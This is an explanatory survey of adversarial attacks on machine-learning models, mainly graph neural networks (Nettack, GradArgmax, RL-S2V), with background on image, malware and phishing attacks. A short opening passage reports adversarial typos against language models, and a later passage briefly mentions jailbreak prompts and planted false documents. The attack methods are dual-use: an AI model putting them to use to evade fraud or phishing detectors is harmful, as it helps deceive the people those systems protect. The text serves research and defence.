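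Large models now tolerate a lot of random noise. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), Zhuo, Ning and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every character in a set of maths problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while the smaller Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typos in 20% of the characters changed 16.0% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion weights, but only 6.0% for one with 9 billion.

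A model that tolerates random typos may still be vulnerable to typos chosen to mislead it. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched for the most harmful typos on models with public weights. The same misspelled questions also lowered the accuracy of larger models whose weights were not public.

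## Why most of the research used pictures, and what a graph changes

Papernot et al. and Dong et al. tested their attacks on pictures, but Biggio et al. ran their main test on PDF files, and Ebrahimi et al. attacked text. Later research used less varied data.

### Counting the papers

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models at the four leading computer-security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran experiments on images, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. The share using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to 50% in 2021, as audio became more popular and a few researchers tried what Apruzzese and colleagues call novel areas, such as graphs and games. About half of the papers studied evasion attacks, and the rest covered poisoning, model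 theft and attacks on privacy.

Security conferences should attract more malware research than most conferences, so the imbalance toward images was probably greater elsewhere. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) identified over 400 papers from three years of the top computer-vision and machine-learning venues. Even at the general machine-learning venues, most of these papers tested visual models.

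Counts for other kinds of data are much lower. *MAB-Malware* (2020) estimates that more than 1,400 papers on attacks and defences had appeared since 2014, about 42 of them on malware. It assigns all the others to images, which can't be right, because HotFlip and its successors attacked text. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found 53 papers on data arranged in tables, across 46 journals and conferences. Graphs attracted more interest, with over a hundred papers in three years according to a later revision of *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018). By comparison, Suri and Suya's *SoK* reviewed more than 164 attacks on image classifiers, counting only black-box ones.

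Language models have since become a major target. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws on 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026 about attacks on large language models and their safety. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the L0 attack that outperformed JSMA, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A Waseda group continues it with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, and had added 2,806 papers by September 2026. Many of the newest are about prompts that make a language model ignore its safety rules, or false documents planted in the sources a model searches. At least three of the 226 papers from August 2026 are about graphs.

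Neither collection sorts its papers by type of data, so they don't show what share of the papers still use images. The categories also overlap now, because many of the newer target models take both pictures and text, and an attacker can still fool them by altering pixels.

### A surprising result and a toy problem

Biggio and Roli date the surge of interest to 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues had shown that invisible changes to an image could fool object-recognition networks. Gradient attacks on PDF malware detectors were just as new, but people had compared image classifiers to human vision, while nobody expected a malware detector to see files as a person does. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the altered pictures show the limits of the analogy between human and machine perception.

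Pictures were also convenient. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow and colleagues intended attacks within a small norm as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would also work on other problems. Goodfellow co-wrote this first-hand account, but it dates from 2018, when the field was already large. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks*, a later forum post, suggests that these attacks are popular because one short equation defines them and they require no knowledge of the subject matter. An attacker on images only needs to find a change δ, no larger than ε, that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y). The PDF attacker also had to know which objects could be added to a file without breaking it, and the Android attacker had to know what a manifest may contain.

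The other explanations rely more on inference. Sun and colleagues name several properties that make graphs hard to attack. Researchers probably chose pictures partly because pictures lack these difficulties, though Sun and colleagues don't argue this.

### Pixels vary continuously, edges do not

FGSM and PGD assume that an attacker can change every input by a small amount. Pixel values in an ordinary image file are not strictly continuous, since they have only 256 levels of brightness. But rounding to the nearest level moves a pixel by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the attack usually survives.

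A graph's edges form an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. Rounding undoes any small change to an entry, as it does with the letters in HotFlip, so the attacker has to flip the whole entry, which adds or deletes an edge. Sun and colleagues list this first among the difficulties of graph attacks, because discrete changes are hard to search efficiently.

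A graph with 3,000 nodes has about 4.5 million node pairs, and each pair is one possible edge flip. An attacker who may flip five edges has roughly 10³¹ combinations to choose from. The gradient can rank the flips, but its estimates can be wrong for a step as large as adding or removing an edge, as they can for changes to keywords and letters.

Some graphs do allow small steps. Sun and colleagues mention traffic networks, in which the edges are roads and each edge has a weight that represents the road's condition. An attacker could change a weight slightly without adding or removing a road.

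### Anyone can check a picture

A paper about images can print the original next to the altered version, so readers can judge whether the change is visible and whether the correct label is still the same. It is not possible to judge either from a drawing of a graph with several thousand nodes.

Sun and colleagues point out that researchers first have to decide what "imperceptible" means for a graph. Their definition requires the distance between the original and altered graphs to stay below a limit, but doesn't specify how to measure that distance. They mention measures based on how many neighbours two nodes share, and note that researchers had closely studied few such measures in connection with attacks. Researchers have since proposed statistical tests for unnoticeable changes.

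The simplest measure of a change to a graph is the number of flipped edges, but very different changes can have the same count. Deleting one friendship within a close group hardly affects a social network, yet it counts the same as deleting the only link between two communities, which splits the network in two.

It can also be unclear whether the original label is still correct after a graph is changed. Adding a citation to an article about genetics doesn't change its topic. But removing a bond from a molecule makes it a different molecule, perhaps with different properties, so a classifier may be right to give it a different label.

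The advantage of pictures is smaller in practice, because most image experiments measure changes with a norm instead of asking viewers. Gilmer and colleagues note that people would hardly notice if a picture moved sideways by one pixel, but for most images this change is large in every norm. If a white pixel replaces a black one anywhere, the L-infinity norm reaches its maximum of 1. They also show pictures that are equally far from an original in the L2 norm, though some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged. Whether someone notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

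### Photographs are separate, linked nodes are not

Goodfellow explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that most machine-learning research has assumed that all training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. An adversarial photograph violates part of this assumption, because it doesn't come from the distribution of ordinary photographs. But the classifier still labels each photograph separately, so altering one test photograph doesn't change the label of another.

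An attacker can change a graph neural network's prediction for one node by altering its neighbours. Sun and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts creditworthiness from a social network, where a dishonest applicant could disguise themselves by adding friendships, without changing their own details.

An edge flip can also affect nodes the attacker isn't targeting. Suppose a two-layer network averages over neighbours, and an attacker links node A, which has 50 neighbours, to node B, which has three others. The new edge can change the output for A, B and all 53 neighbours, or 55 nodes in total. In an image experiment, the success rate is an average over separate trials, each with its own budget. With a graph, researchers have to say whether the attacker has a budget for each target node or one budget for the whole graph, because the two settings test different things.

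This difference disappears when the task is to classify whole graphs. Molecules in a dataset, each with its own label, are as separate from one another as photographs are. But most of the attacks that Sun and colleagues surveyed targeted single nodes.

### When the model learns from the altered data

An image classifier normally finishes training before any test pictures arrive. Many graph experiments instead use transductive learning, in which the model trains on the whole graph, including the nodes it will later classify, but with labels for only some nodes. If an attacker changes edges before training, the model learns its weights from the altered graph.

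Sun and colleagues cover both situations with one formula. For a single graph, the attacker chooses an altered version Ĝ that solves this problem:

maximise Σᵢ L(f_θ*(cᵢ, Ĝ), yᵢ), where θ* = arg min_θ Σⱼ L(f_θ(cⱼ, G′), yⱼ)

Here cᵢ is a node the attacker wants the model to misclassify, yᵢ is its label, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The second part describes training, which looks for the weights θ* with the lowest loss on the training graph G′. In an evasion attack, G′ is the original graph, so θ* stays the same whatever the attacker does. In a poisoning attack, G′ is the altered graph Ĝ, so each edge flip changes the weights as well as the input.

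Planning a poisoning attack takes much more computation, because the attacker would have to retrain the model to measure the exact effect of each flip. If training took one second, trying all 4.5 million flips in the 3,000-node graph would take 52 days, and that would be just to choose the first flip.

The contrast between a fixed image model and a retrained graph model comes partly from how researchers set up their experiments. An attacker can alter a graph after a transductive model has finished training, which is evasion, and can also poison an image dataset. Sun and colleagues describe inductive learning, in which the model classifies items it has never seen, as the most realistic setting, but they found few studies of node classification that used it. Their example is one organisation training a model on a public social network and another applying it to a private one.

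### Shared datasets, ready-made models and contests

Researchers who chose images could download MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, as well as already trained networks. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 80% of the 88 papers they reviewed used benchmarks like these. Most researchers also attacked models they had set up themselves, probably because companies rarely let outsiders test commercial systems. Security data is also harder to share than images because it may contain customers' private information or reveal how a detector works.

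Researchers working with the image datasets developed a common way of scoring results. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes a "standard" threat model in which a network counts as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of altered test items correctly. Researchers could therefore compare a new attack or defence directly with earlier ones.

Contests such as the NIPS 2017 one may have drawn more people to work on images, but other fields had contests too. MLSEC, a security competition, included a malware challenge in 2020 and a phishing challenge in 2021.

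Graph researchers also had shared datasets, such as the citation networks Cora and Citeseer. But Sun and colleagues found that each paper defined the problem differently, and that nobody could say which attack or defence was best.

### Would a real attacker make small changes?

The standard image experiment gives the attacker a random test picture and a small budget. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences, and asked which real attackers would have to follow them. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

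| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given item, with changes nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given item, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and human guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam or malware |
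| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The standard rules are closest to the top row. The pirate in the second row can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the match and will tolerate poor quality. Spammers often design their images from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with.

Many papers justify studying small changes with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over or go missing without an attacker, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

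Gilmer and colleagues apply the same criticism to malware defences that assume the attacker will change only a few features. A malware author can rewrite or encrypt the program in any way that keeps it working, and has no reason to limit how many of the detector's features change. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, which based its rules about what an attacker can do on actual attacks.

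Four years later, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the records of a company that detects phishing websites. In July 2022 its system, which uses several image classifiers, had returned uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated or involved 40 frequently targeted sites. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks that don't require computing a gradient, such as blurring the logo (23 pages), cropping (20) or leaving out the company's name (16).

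However, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients even for the pages they examined. In their conference slides, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

In the 2021 MLSEC phishing challenge, contestants had to get ten web pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The winners, a team of two, relied on their knowledge of web code and needed only 320 queries. Another team, which probably automated its search, needed 9,982. But the winning entry came on the last day of the 42-day contest, so an attack without gradients can still take a lot of skilled work.

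*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients or send it queries, and many of its features depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The lack of query access is a bigger obstacle than the hidden weights, because attackers on commercial image classifiers got around hidden weights by using queries to train surrogate models.

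*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the six most studied kinds of attack with how 271 practitioners use AI. All six could occur in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had access to information that real attackers seldom have.

### Small changes as a test of the model

The case for small changes is stronger if the aim is to study the model. The experimenter fixes the pictures and the maximum size of the change, and counts any wrong answer as an error. This makes it possible to compare two networks without guessing what an attacker wants or can do. Gilmer and colleagues accept this use, but criticise papers that present such experiments as security research. They conclude that errors found by optimisation "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible".

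Biggio defended his work on similar grounds in a 2022 Twitter exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that optimising an adversarial example is the easy part of an attack, and that the hard part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern. Biggio agreed that norms are of little use for malware and that a complete antivirus system is harder to evade than a single model, but said the experiments were meant to show that some designs are much less secure than others.

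The method has limits even as a test of the model. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, as in the PDF experiment. A network that scores better because it resists tiny changes may also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that such a network would be preferable for classifying stop signs.

For graphs, a small budget can have a more practical justification. A fraudster can add links from accounts they control but usually can't alter strangers' friendships, so they can change only a limited number of edges even if nobody inspects the graph.

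## The first attacks on graph neural networks

In 2018 two groups attacked graph neural networks at almost the same time. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented Nettack, which changes a few links and features so that a network misclassifies one chosen node. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks based on reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm and gradients.

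To choose which PDF keywords to change, Biggio and colleagues had considered both measuring the score after every possible change and using a single gradient. Nettack uses the first approach for links, and the gradient method of Dai and colleagues uses the second. Neither paper cites the PDF attack, so any influence is undocumented. Zügner and colleagues do cite Biggio, Fumera and Roli for the distinction between poisoning and evasion. They also list JSMA and the Android attack among the gradient methods they consider poorly suited to discrete data.

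### What a graph convolutional network computes

Both groups attacked the graph convolutional network that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, had introduced. The two-layer version computes the class probabilities of all nodes at once:

Z = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â X W⁽⁰⁾) · W⁽¹⁾)

X is a table with one row of features for each node, and W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾ are the learned weights. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Without Â, this would be an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own features. Â mixes in the neighbours. It is the adjacency matrix with two changes: every node gets a link to itself, so that its own features count too, and every 1 becomes a weight:

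Â_uv = 1/√(d_u · d_v)

Here d_u is the number of links node u has, plus one for the link to itself. If u and v are different nodes with no link between them, Â_uv is 0. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own features and those of its neighbours. Neighbours with fewer links get larger weights. For a node with two links, a neighbour that also has two links gets a weight of 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3, while a neighbour with eleven links gets 1/√(3 × 12) = 1/6.

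Kipf and Welling tested the network on Cora, a collection of 2,708 scientific articles on seven subjects, joined by 5,429 citation links. The features record which of 1,433 words each article contains. They trained the network on all the articles and links but only 20 labels per subject, then measured its accuracy on 1,000 articles whose labels they had withheld.

### Outvoting the neighbours

A simplified network shows why this averaging is easy to exploit. Suppose each node has a single score, positive for the correct class and negative for a wrong one, and the network takes the plain average of a target and its neighbours. The target scores +1 and its two neighbours score +1 and +0.5, so the average is 0.83. Without changing any node's features, an attacker links the target to nodes that each score −1. The first new link lowers the average to 0.38, the second to 0.10 and the third to −0.08,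 which changes the prediction.

A target with 20 neighbours and the same average of 0.83 is much harder to attack. Three new links lower its average only to 0.60, and making it negative takes 18.

Deleting links is a weaker attack than adding them, because a new link can bring in a value from anywhere in the graph. In the first example, the attacker can remove either neighbour or both, but the average never falls below 0.75 because every remaining value is positive.

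*Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the weakness using the breakdown point, a measure from statistics. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the inputs that someone has to control to push the result as far as they like. It is 1/(n + 1) for an average of n values, since adding one extreme value is enough, and one half for a median.

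They then trained a two-layer GCN and tested every possible single-link change for every node. On Cora, adding one link could change the prediction for 79.57% of the nodes, while deleting one could change it for only 14.26%. On Citeseer, the figures were 84.66% and 13.77%. Even an article whose 12 links all connected it to articles of its own class was assigned a different class after one link was added. A real node can have a stronger effect than the −1 in the example, and Chen and colleagues put no limit on how unusual the new link could be.

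### How Nettack chooses a change

Nettack attacks one target node, v₀, which the model assigns to class c_old. The attacker looks for the altered graph that does most to raise the probability of some other class c above that of c_old:

maximise ln Z*(v₀, c) − ln Z*(v₀, c_old), over all altered graphs within the budget and all c ≠ c_old

Z* holds the probabilities from a network trained on the altered graph, so the problem has two levels, as in Sun and colleagues' formula for poisoning. The budget counts each flipped link and each changed feature as one change. On citation networks, a feature change adds or removes a word in an article.

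The attacker also controls only certain nodes, and every change must involve one of them. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target itself. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes, as when a fraudster hijacks several accounts to change how a system classifies a different one.

Zügner and colleagues make the problem manageable by avoiding repeated retraining. They train a surrogate model once, on the original graph, and keep its weights fixed while they plan the attack. They then train the real target model on the altered graph. Nettack is therefore designed as an evasion attack on one model, and it works only if the changes also fool a different model trained on the altered graph.

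They also remove ReLU from the surrogate. Nothing then separates the two layers, and the two sets of weights merge into one:

softmax(Â Â X W⁽⁰⁾ W⁽¹⁾) = softmax(Â²XW)

Softmax divides the exponentiated scores of a node's classes by the same total, which cancels out when the attacker compares two classes, so the attack can work directly with the logits in Â²XW. It tries to maximise the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of c_old. The surrogate misclassifies the target once this difference is positive.

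Removing ReLU lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed the same linear model as a classifier in its own right and found that it performed about as well as the GCN on citation and social networks. They had suspected that most of a GCN's benefit comes from averaging over neighbours. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) used the same simplification for its surrogate.

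With the surrogate in place, Nettack repeats these steps:

1. List every link flip and feature change that the rules allow.
2. Calculate the surrogate's new score after each one.
3. Make the change with the highest score.
4. Stop when the budget is spent.

The rules exclude links that would noticeably change how connections are distributed across the graph, and words that would look out of place in an article.

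### Exact scores at low cost

Step 2 would be slow if Nettack had to multiply the matrices again for every candidate. But a link flip leaves XW unchanged, and the target's logits depend only on the target's row of Â². For another node u, the entry in that row is:

[Â²]_v₀u = (a/d_v₀ + a/d_u + Σₖ 1/dₖ) / √(d_v₀ · d_u)

Here a is 1 if the target and u are linked and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the neighbours k that they share. Flipping the link between two nodes m and n changes only d_m, d_n and the terms for routes that pass through those nodes. Nettack subtracts the old terms and adds the new ones, which takes a fixed amount of time per entry. Most entries are 0 because a two-layer network uses only nodes within two links of the target.

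A direct attack also has few candidate links. A graph of 2,810 nodes has almost 4 million possible links, but only 2,809 of them involve the target.

Feature changes are easier still. As long as the links and the leading wrong class stay the same, the surrogate is linear in X, so the gradient gives the exact effect of every change. For word i in article u, it is:

[Â²]_v₀u · (W_ic − W_ic_old)

The first factor is the influence of article u on the target, and the second is how much more the word counts towards class c than towards c_old. The attacker is like a spammer who knows the fixed weights of a naive Bayes filter. Gradients give the exact effect of changing a feature but not of changing a link, so Nettack uses them for features and calculates the effect of link changes directly.

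Choosing the best change at each step doesn't guarantee the best combination of changes. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) credits Nettack with pioneering targeted attacks of this kind, but points out that they have no theoretical guarantee of how effective the changes will be.

### What Nettack did to three datasets

Zügner and colleagues used Polblogs, a network of 1,222 American political blogs, and versions of Cora and Citeseer. In each of five random splits, they chose 40 target nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 classified with the highest confidence, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 at random. The attacker could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two. In influencer attacks, the attacker controlled five random neighbours of the target.

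They compared Nettack with two direct attacks. One was a version of FGSM that keeps every entry at 0 or 1, and the other added links to random nodes of other classes. After each attack, they trained a GCN on the altered graph. They also trained a column network (CLN), which is another kind of graph network, and DeepWalk, which learns from random walks along the links and ignores features. These are the shares of targets that the models still classified correctly:

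| Attack | GCN, Cora | CLN, Cora | DeepWalk, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The direct attack fooled the GCN on almost every target in Cora, and it transferred to DeepWalk, which works quite differently from the surrogate. Attacks through influencers were far less effective, and on Polblogs they hardly worked, probably because averaging dilutes a change to a single neighbour. In the averaging example, pushing the neighbour at +0.5 down to −0.5 only lowers the target's average from 0.83 to 0.50, because the average also includes the target's own score and the other neighbour's.

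Nettack doesn't need to know the whole graph. A direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker knew only the 10% of Cora closest to the target, though it needed more changes. Influencer attacks needed about 75% of the graph. On the surrogate model, changing links had more effect than changing words. When Nettack could change both, about three changes on average were enough to misclassify the target. An extended version of the paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), identified patterns in the changes, as a first step towards detecting such attacks.

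The direct attack succeeded almost every time in large part because its budget was generous. In the simplified network, a target with d links has d + 1 values to average, including its own. If all scores lie between −1 and +1, adding d + 2 links to nodes at −1 makes the average negative, however many links the target has. Zügner and colleagues chose this budget because well-connected nodes are harder to attack, and it removes most of that advantage. After the attack, the model correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with at least 100.

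Well-connected nodes are harder to attack when the attacker's budget is fixed. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks in over 453,000 training runs, with budgets of one to five edges. On the citation networks, the attacks caused undefended models to misclassify only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets. The usual way of choosing targets, which later researchers copied from Nettack, includes too few such nodes, so Ngo and colleagues conclude that published results exaggerate how fragile graph neural networks are.

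The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues shows that poisoning, though harder to plan, can do more damage than evasion. When they used Nettack to make one-edge changes to three citation networks, retraining the models on the altered graphs raised the average misclassification rate from 27.76% to 32.48%.

### How badly gradients fail

Zügner and colleagues say Nettack outperforms FGSM because gradient methods "are not optimal for discrete data". Their results on two of the three datasets support this only weakly. On Cora, the GCN still classified 3% of targets correctly after FGSM and 1% after Nettack. With 40 targets in each of five splits, that is a difference of about four nodes. On Citeseer, the difference was five percentage points.

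Polblogs is the exception. FGSM left 41% of the targets correctly classified, compared with 6% for Nettack, and even random links did better than FGSM. Random links may have done better partly because the blogs have only two classes, liberal and conservative, so every link to the other class pushes the target towards the same wrong answer, whereas on Cora such links pull towards six different subjects. This doesn't explain why FGSM did so poorly, however, and the paper gives few details of how FGSM was adapted to graphs.

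The paper also plots the gradient against the actual change in loss for several changes to the adjacency matrix. In two of the plots, the signs differ, so the gradient predicts that a flip will help when it will hurt, or the reverse. These plots show that such errors occur, but there are too few plots to show how common the errors are.

The simplified network shows where the error comes from. For the first new link to a node at −1, the derivative predicts that the average will change by −0.61, but the actual change is −0.46. The derivative is calculated for a tiny fraction of a link, when the target still has only three values to average, whereas a complete link adds a fourth. The estimate is therefore a third too large, but the proportion is the same for every possible new neighbour, so the ranking is still correct.

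With the GCN's own weights, the error varies from one candidate to another. Suppose a target and its two neighbours each have two links and a score of 1, so the target's weighted sum is also 1. The attacker considers linking the target to a node with one link and a score of 0.57. The derivative, taken before the link is added, gives this node a weight of 1/√(3 × 2), or 0.41. Adding the link gives both nodes one more link, which lowers the weight to 1/√(4 × 3), or 0.29. As a result, the derivative predicts that the sum will rise by 0.010, but it falls by 0.008. The sign is wrong here because the true effect is close to zero, and an attacker who always takes the largest derivative would not choose this link anyway. Errors in ranking the strongest candidates would matter more.

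Later papers confirmed that the problem is general. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proved that flipping the edge with the best gradient may not improve the attacker's objective. An attacker on images can shrink the step until the gradient is accurate enough, but an edge flip has a fixed size. According to *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022), edges that share a node also influence each other's gradients in a two-layer network, so flipping one edge can make the other edges' gradients outdated.

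In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of error by trying random links of each node in a version of Cora. For every node, they found several flips whose gradient had the wrong sign. They also found pairs of flips that lowered the loss when made separately but raised it when made together, or the reverse. They conclude that such cases are not rare, but don't report what share of all flips is affected.

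Gradient attacks can still do well in practice. Ngo and colleagues benchmarked seven attacks on citation networks. Nettack had the best average rank, 1.64, and FGA, a gradient attack, came second with 3.10. When each attack could change one edge and the GCN was then retrained, Nettack fooled it on 33.5% of targets in Cora and FGA on 30.0%.

The order reversed on two networks of Wikipedia pages, where linked pages often belong to different classes. FGA ranked first there and Nettack second to last. On one of these networks, changing a single edge chosen by FGA fooled a GCN that had not been retrained 62.4% of the time, compared with 1.9% for an edge chosen by Nettack. Nettack's scores are exact only for its linear surrogate, so they are of little use if the surrogate approximates the target model poorly.

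### Learning to attack by trial and error

Dai and colleagues studied only evasion attacks, which leave the target model's weights unchanged. The attacker may change edges but not features. Their main method, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. Each action adds or deletes one edge. After the last permitted change, the reward is +1 if the classifier gives a wrong answer and −1 if it is still right. The attacker therefore needs only the classifier's predicted labels.

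The program learns a function Q, which estimates the final reward that an action will lead to. Scoring every possible edge would take too long on a large graph, so RL-S2V chooses the two ends of the edge one after the other:

Q₁(s, u) = max_v Q₂(s, u, v)

Here s consists of the target and the graph as altered so far. Q₁ estimates the best result possible with node u as one end of the edge. RL-S2V first picks the node u with the highest Q₁, then the node v with the highest Q₂. On Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, this takes about 5,400 scores per edge, compared with about 3.7 million if every pair of nodes were scored.

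Both functions are themselves graph neural networks of a type called structure2vec, and RL-S2V uses the same two for all targets. After training, it can therefore propose changes for nodes and graphs it has not attacked before, without querying the classifier about them. DistFlip later did something similar for text, but it learned by imitating a gradient attack.

### GradArgmax and the genetic algorithm

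The white-box method, GradArgmax, needs a derivative of the loss for every pair of nodes, including pairs without a link. Dai and colleagues give each pair a coefficient α_uv, which is 1 if the two nodes are linked and 0 if they aren't, and multiply every message between the two nodes by it. The network's output stays the same, because messages between unlinked nodes are multiplied by 0, but the loss now has a derivative with respect to every α_uv.

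A positive derivative means increasing α_uv would raise the loss, so the attacker should add the edge if it is missing. If the derivative is negative, the attacker should remove the edge if it exists. GradArgmax makes the permitted flip whose derivative has the largest absolute value, then repeats this until it has used up the budget.

Suppose a missing edge has a derivative of +0.8, and two existing edges have derivatives of −0.5 and +1.2. The attacker would add the missing edge. The edge with derivative +1.2 already exists, and deleting it should lower the loss.

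HotFlip relies on the same property of gradients, since it uses derivatives for letters that don't appear in the text. Dai and colleagues cite FGSM and other image attacks, but not HotFlip. Their method considers all pairs of nodes, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. They note that it can't handle large graphs without further approximation.

Their genetic algorithm needs the classifier's confidence but no gradients. It starts with 100 altered versions of the graph and runs for ten rounds:

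1. Score each version by the classifier's loss.
2. Select versions, favouring those with high loss.
3. Combine pairs of them by mixing their edges.
4. Move one end of some altered edges to another node at random.

This method borrows from image attacks, and the paper cites one that used a similar evolutionary search to find a few pixels to change.

### Deleting one citation

For the node experiments, Dai and colleagues allowed the attacker to delete a single edge within two links of the target. They tested this on Cora, Citeseer, a larger citation network called Pubmed, and Finance, a graph of one day's e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million nodes, on which the classifier had to recognise abnormal transactions. They also tried every permitted deletion, which shows the most that any attack could achieve. This is the accuracy of the GCN, in per cent:

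| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 71.6 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | 78.5 | 67.6 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| GradArgmax | 71.3 | 63.0 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 71.2 | 63.7 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| RL-S2V | 71.2 | 62.7 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Exhaustive search | 70.7 | 62.5 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

On Cora, RL-S2V reduced accuracy by 9.8 points and GradArgmax by 9.7, where the maximum possible was 10.3. That GradArgmax came so close to the maximum suggests that gradients are not generally misleading on graphs. But this is an easy test for a gradient method, because each target has only a few edges within reach and the attack deletes only one, so it doesn't have to account for interactions between flips.

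RL-S2V lowered the classifier's accuracy on 500 new articles in Cora from 80.2% to 75.0% without querying the classifier. Exhaustive search lowered it to 70.8%, so the learned strategy achieved a little over half of the possible reduction.

The small drop in accuracy is due more to the rule than to the strength of the network. Chen and colleagues found that deleting a link can change the prediction for far fewer articles than adding one. Dai and colleagues had found that accuracy would fall to 60% or lower if the attacker could change two links. They did not allow this because most nodes have few links, and changing two might alter the correct label. They also tried a simple defence, dropping random links during training, which reduced the success of the attacks by about one point.

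### Where the gradient attack did poorly

Dai and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies whole graphs. They generated 15,000 random graphs, each made up of one, two or three separate pieces, and trained structure2vec to tell how many pieces a graph has. The correct answer is always known in this task, so they could reject any change that altered it, such as a new edge joining two pieces. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for a network that passes information along four links:

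| Attack | 15–20 nodes | 40–50 nodes | 90–100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Random change | 95.1 | 82.8 | 80.9 |
| GradArgmax | 95.8 | 70.5 | 67.8 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.3 | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| RL-S2V | 70.2 | 58.7 | 64.5 |

On the smallest graphs, GradArgmax did no better than random changes, although it had full access to the model. The genetic algorithm, which had access only to the classifier's confidence, did by far the most damage.

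Dai and colleagues suggest that the cause is pooling, the final step in which the network combines the vectors of all the nodes into one vector for the graph. During backpropagation, this step passes the gradient to every node, so the derivatives for most edges look alike and are little help in finding the useful ones. A classifier for single nodes has no such step, which would explain why GradArgmax worked on Cora. They didn't test this explanation, and it only partly fits the results. Pooling combines the most nodes in the largest graphs, yet GradArgmax came within about six points of the genetic algorithm on those graphs.

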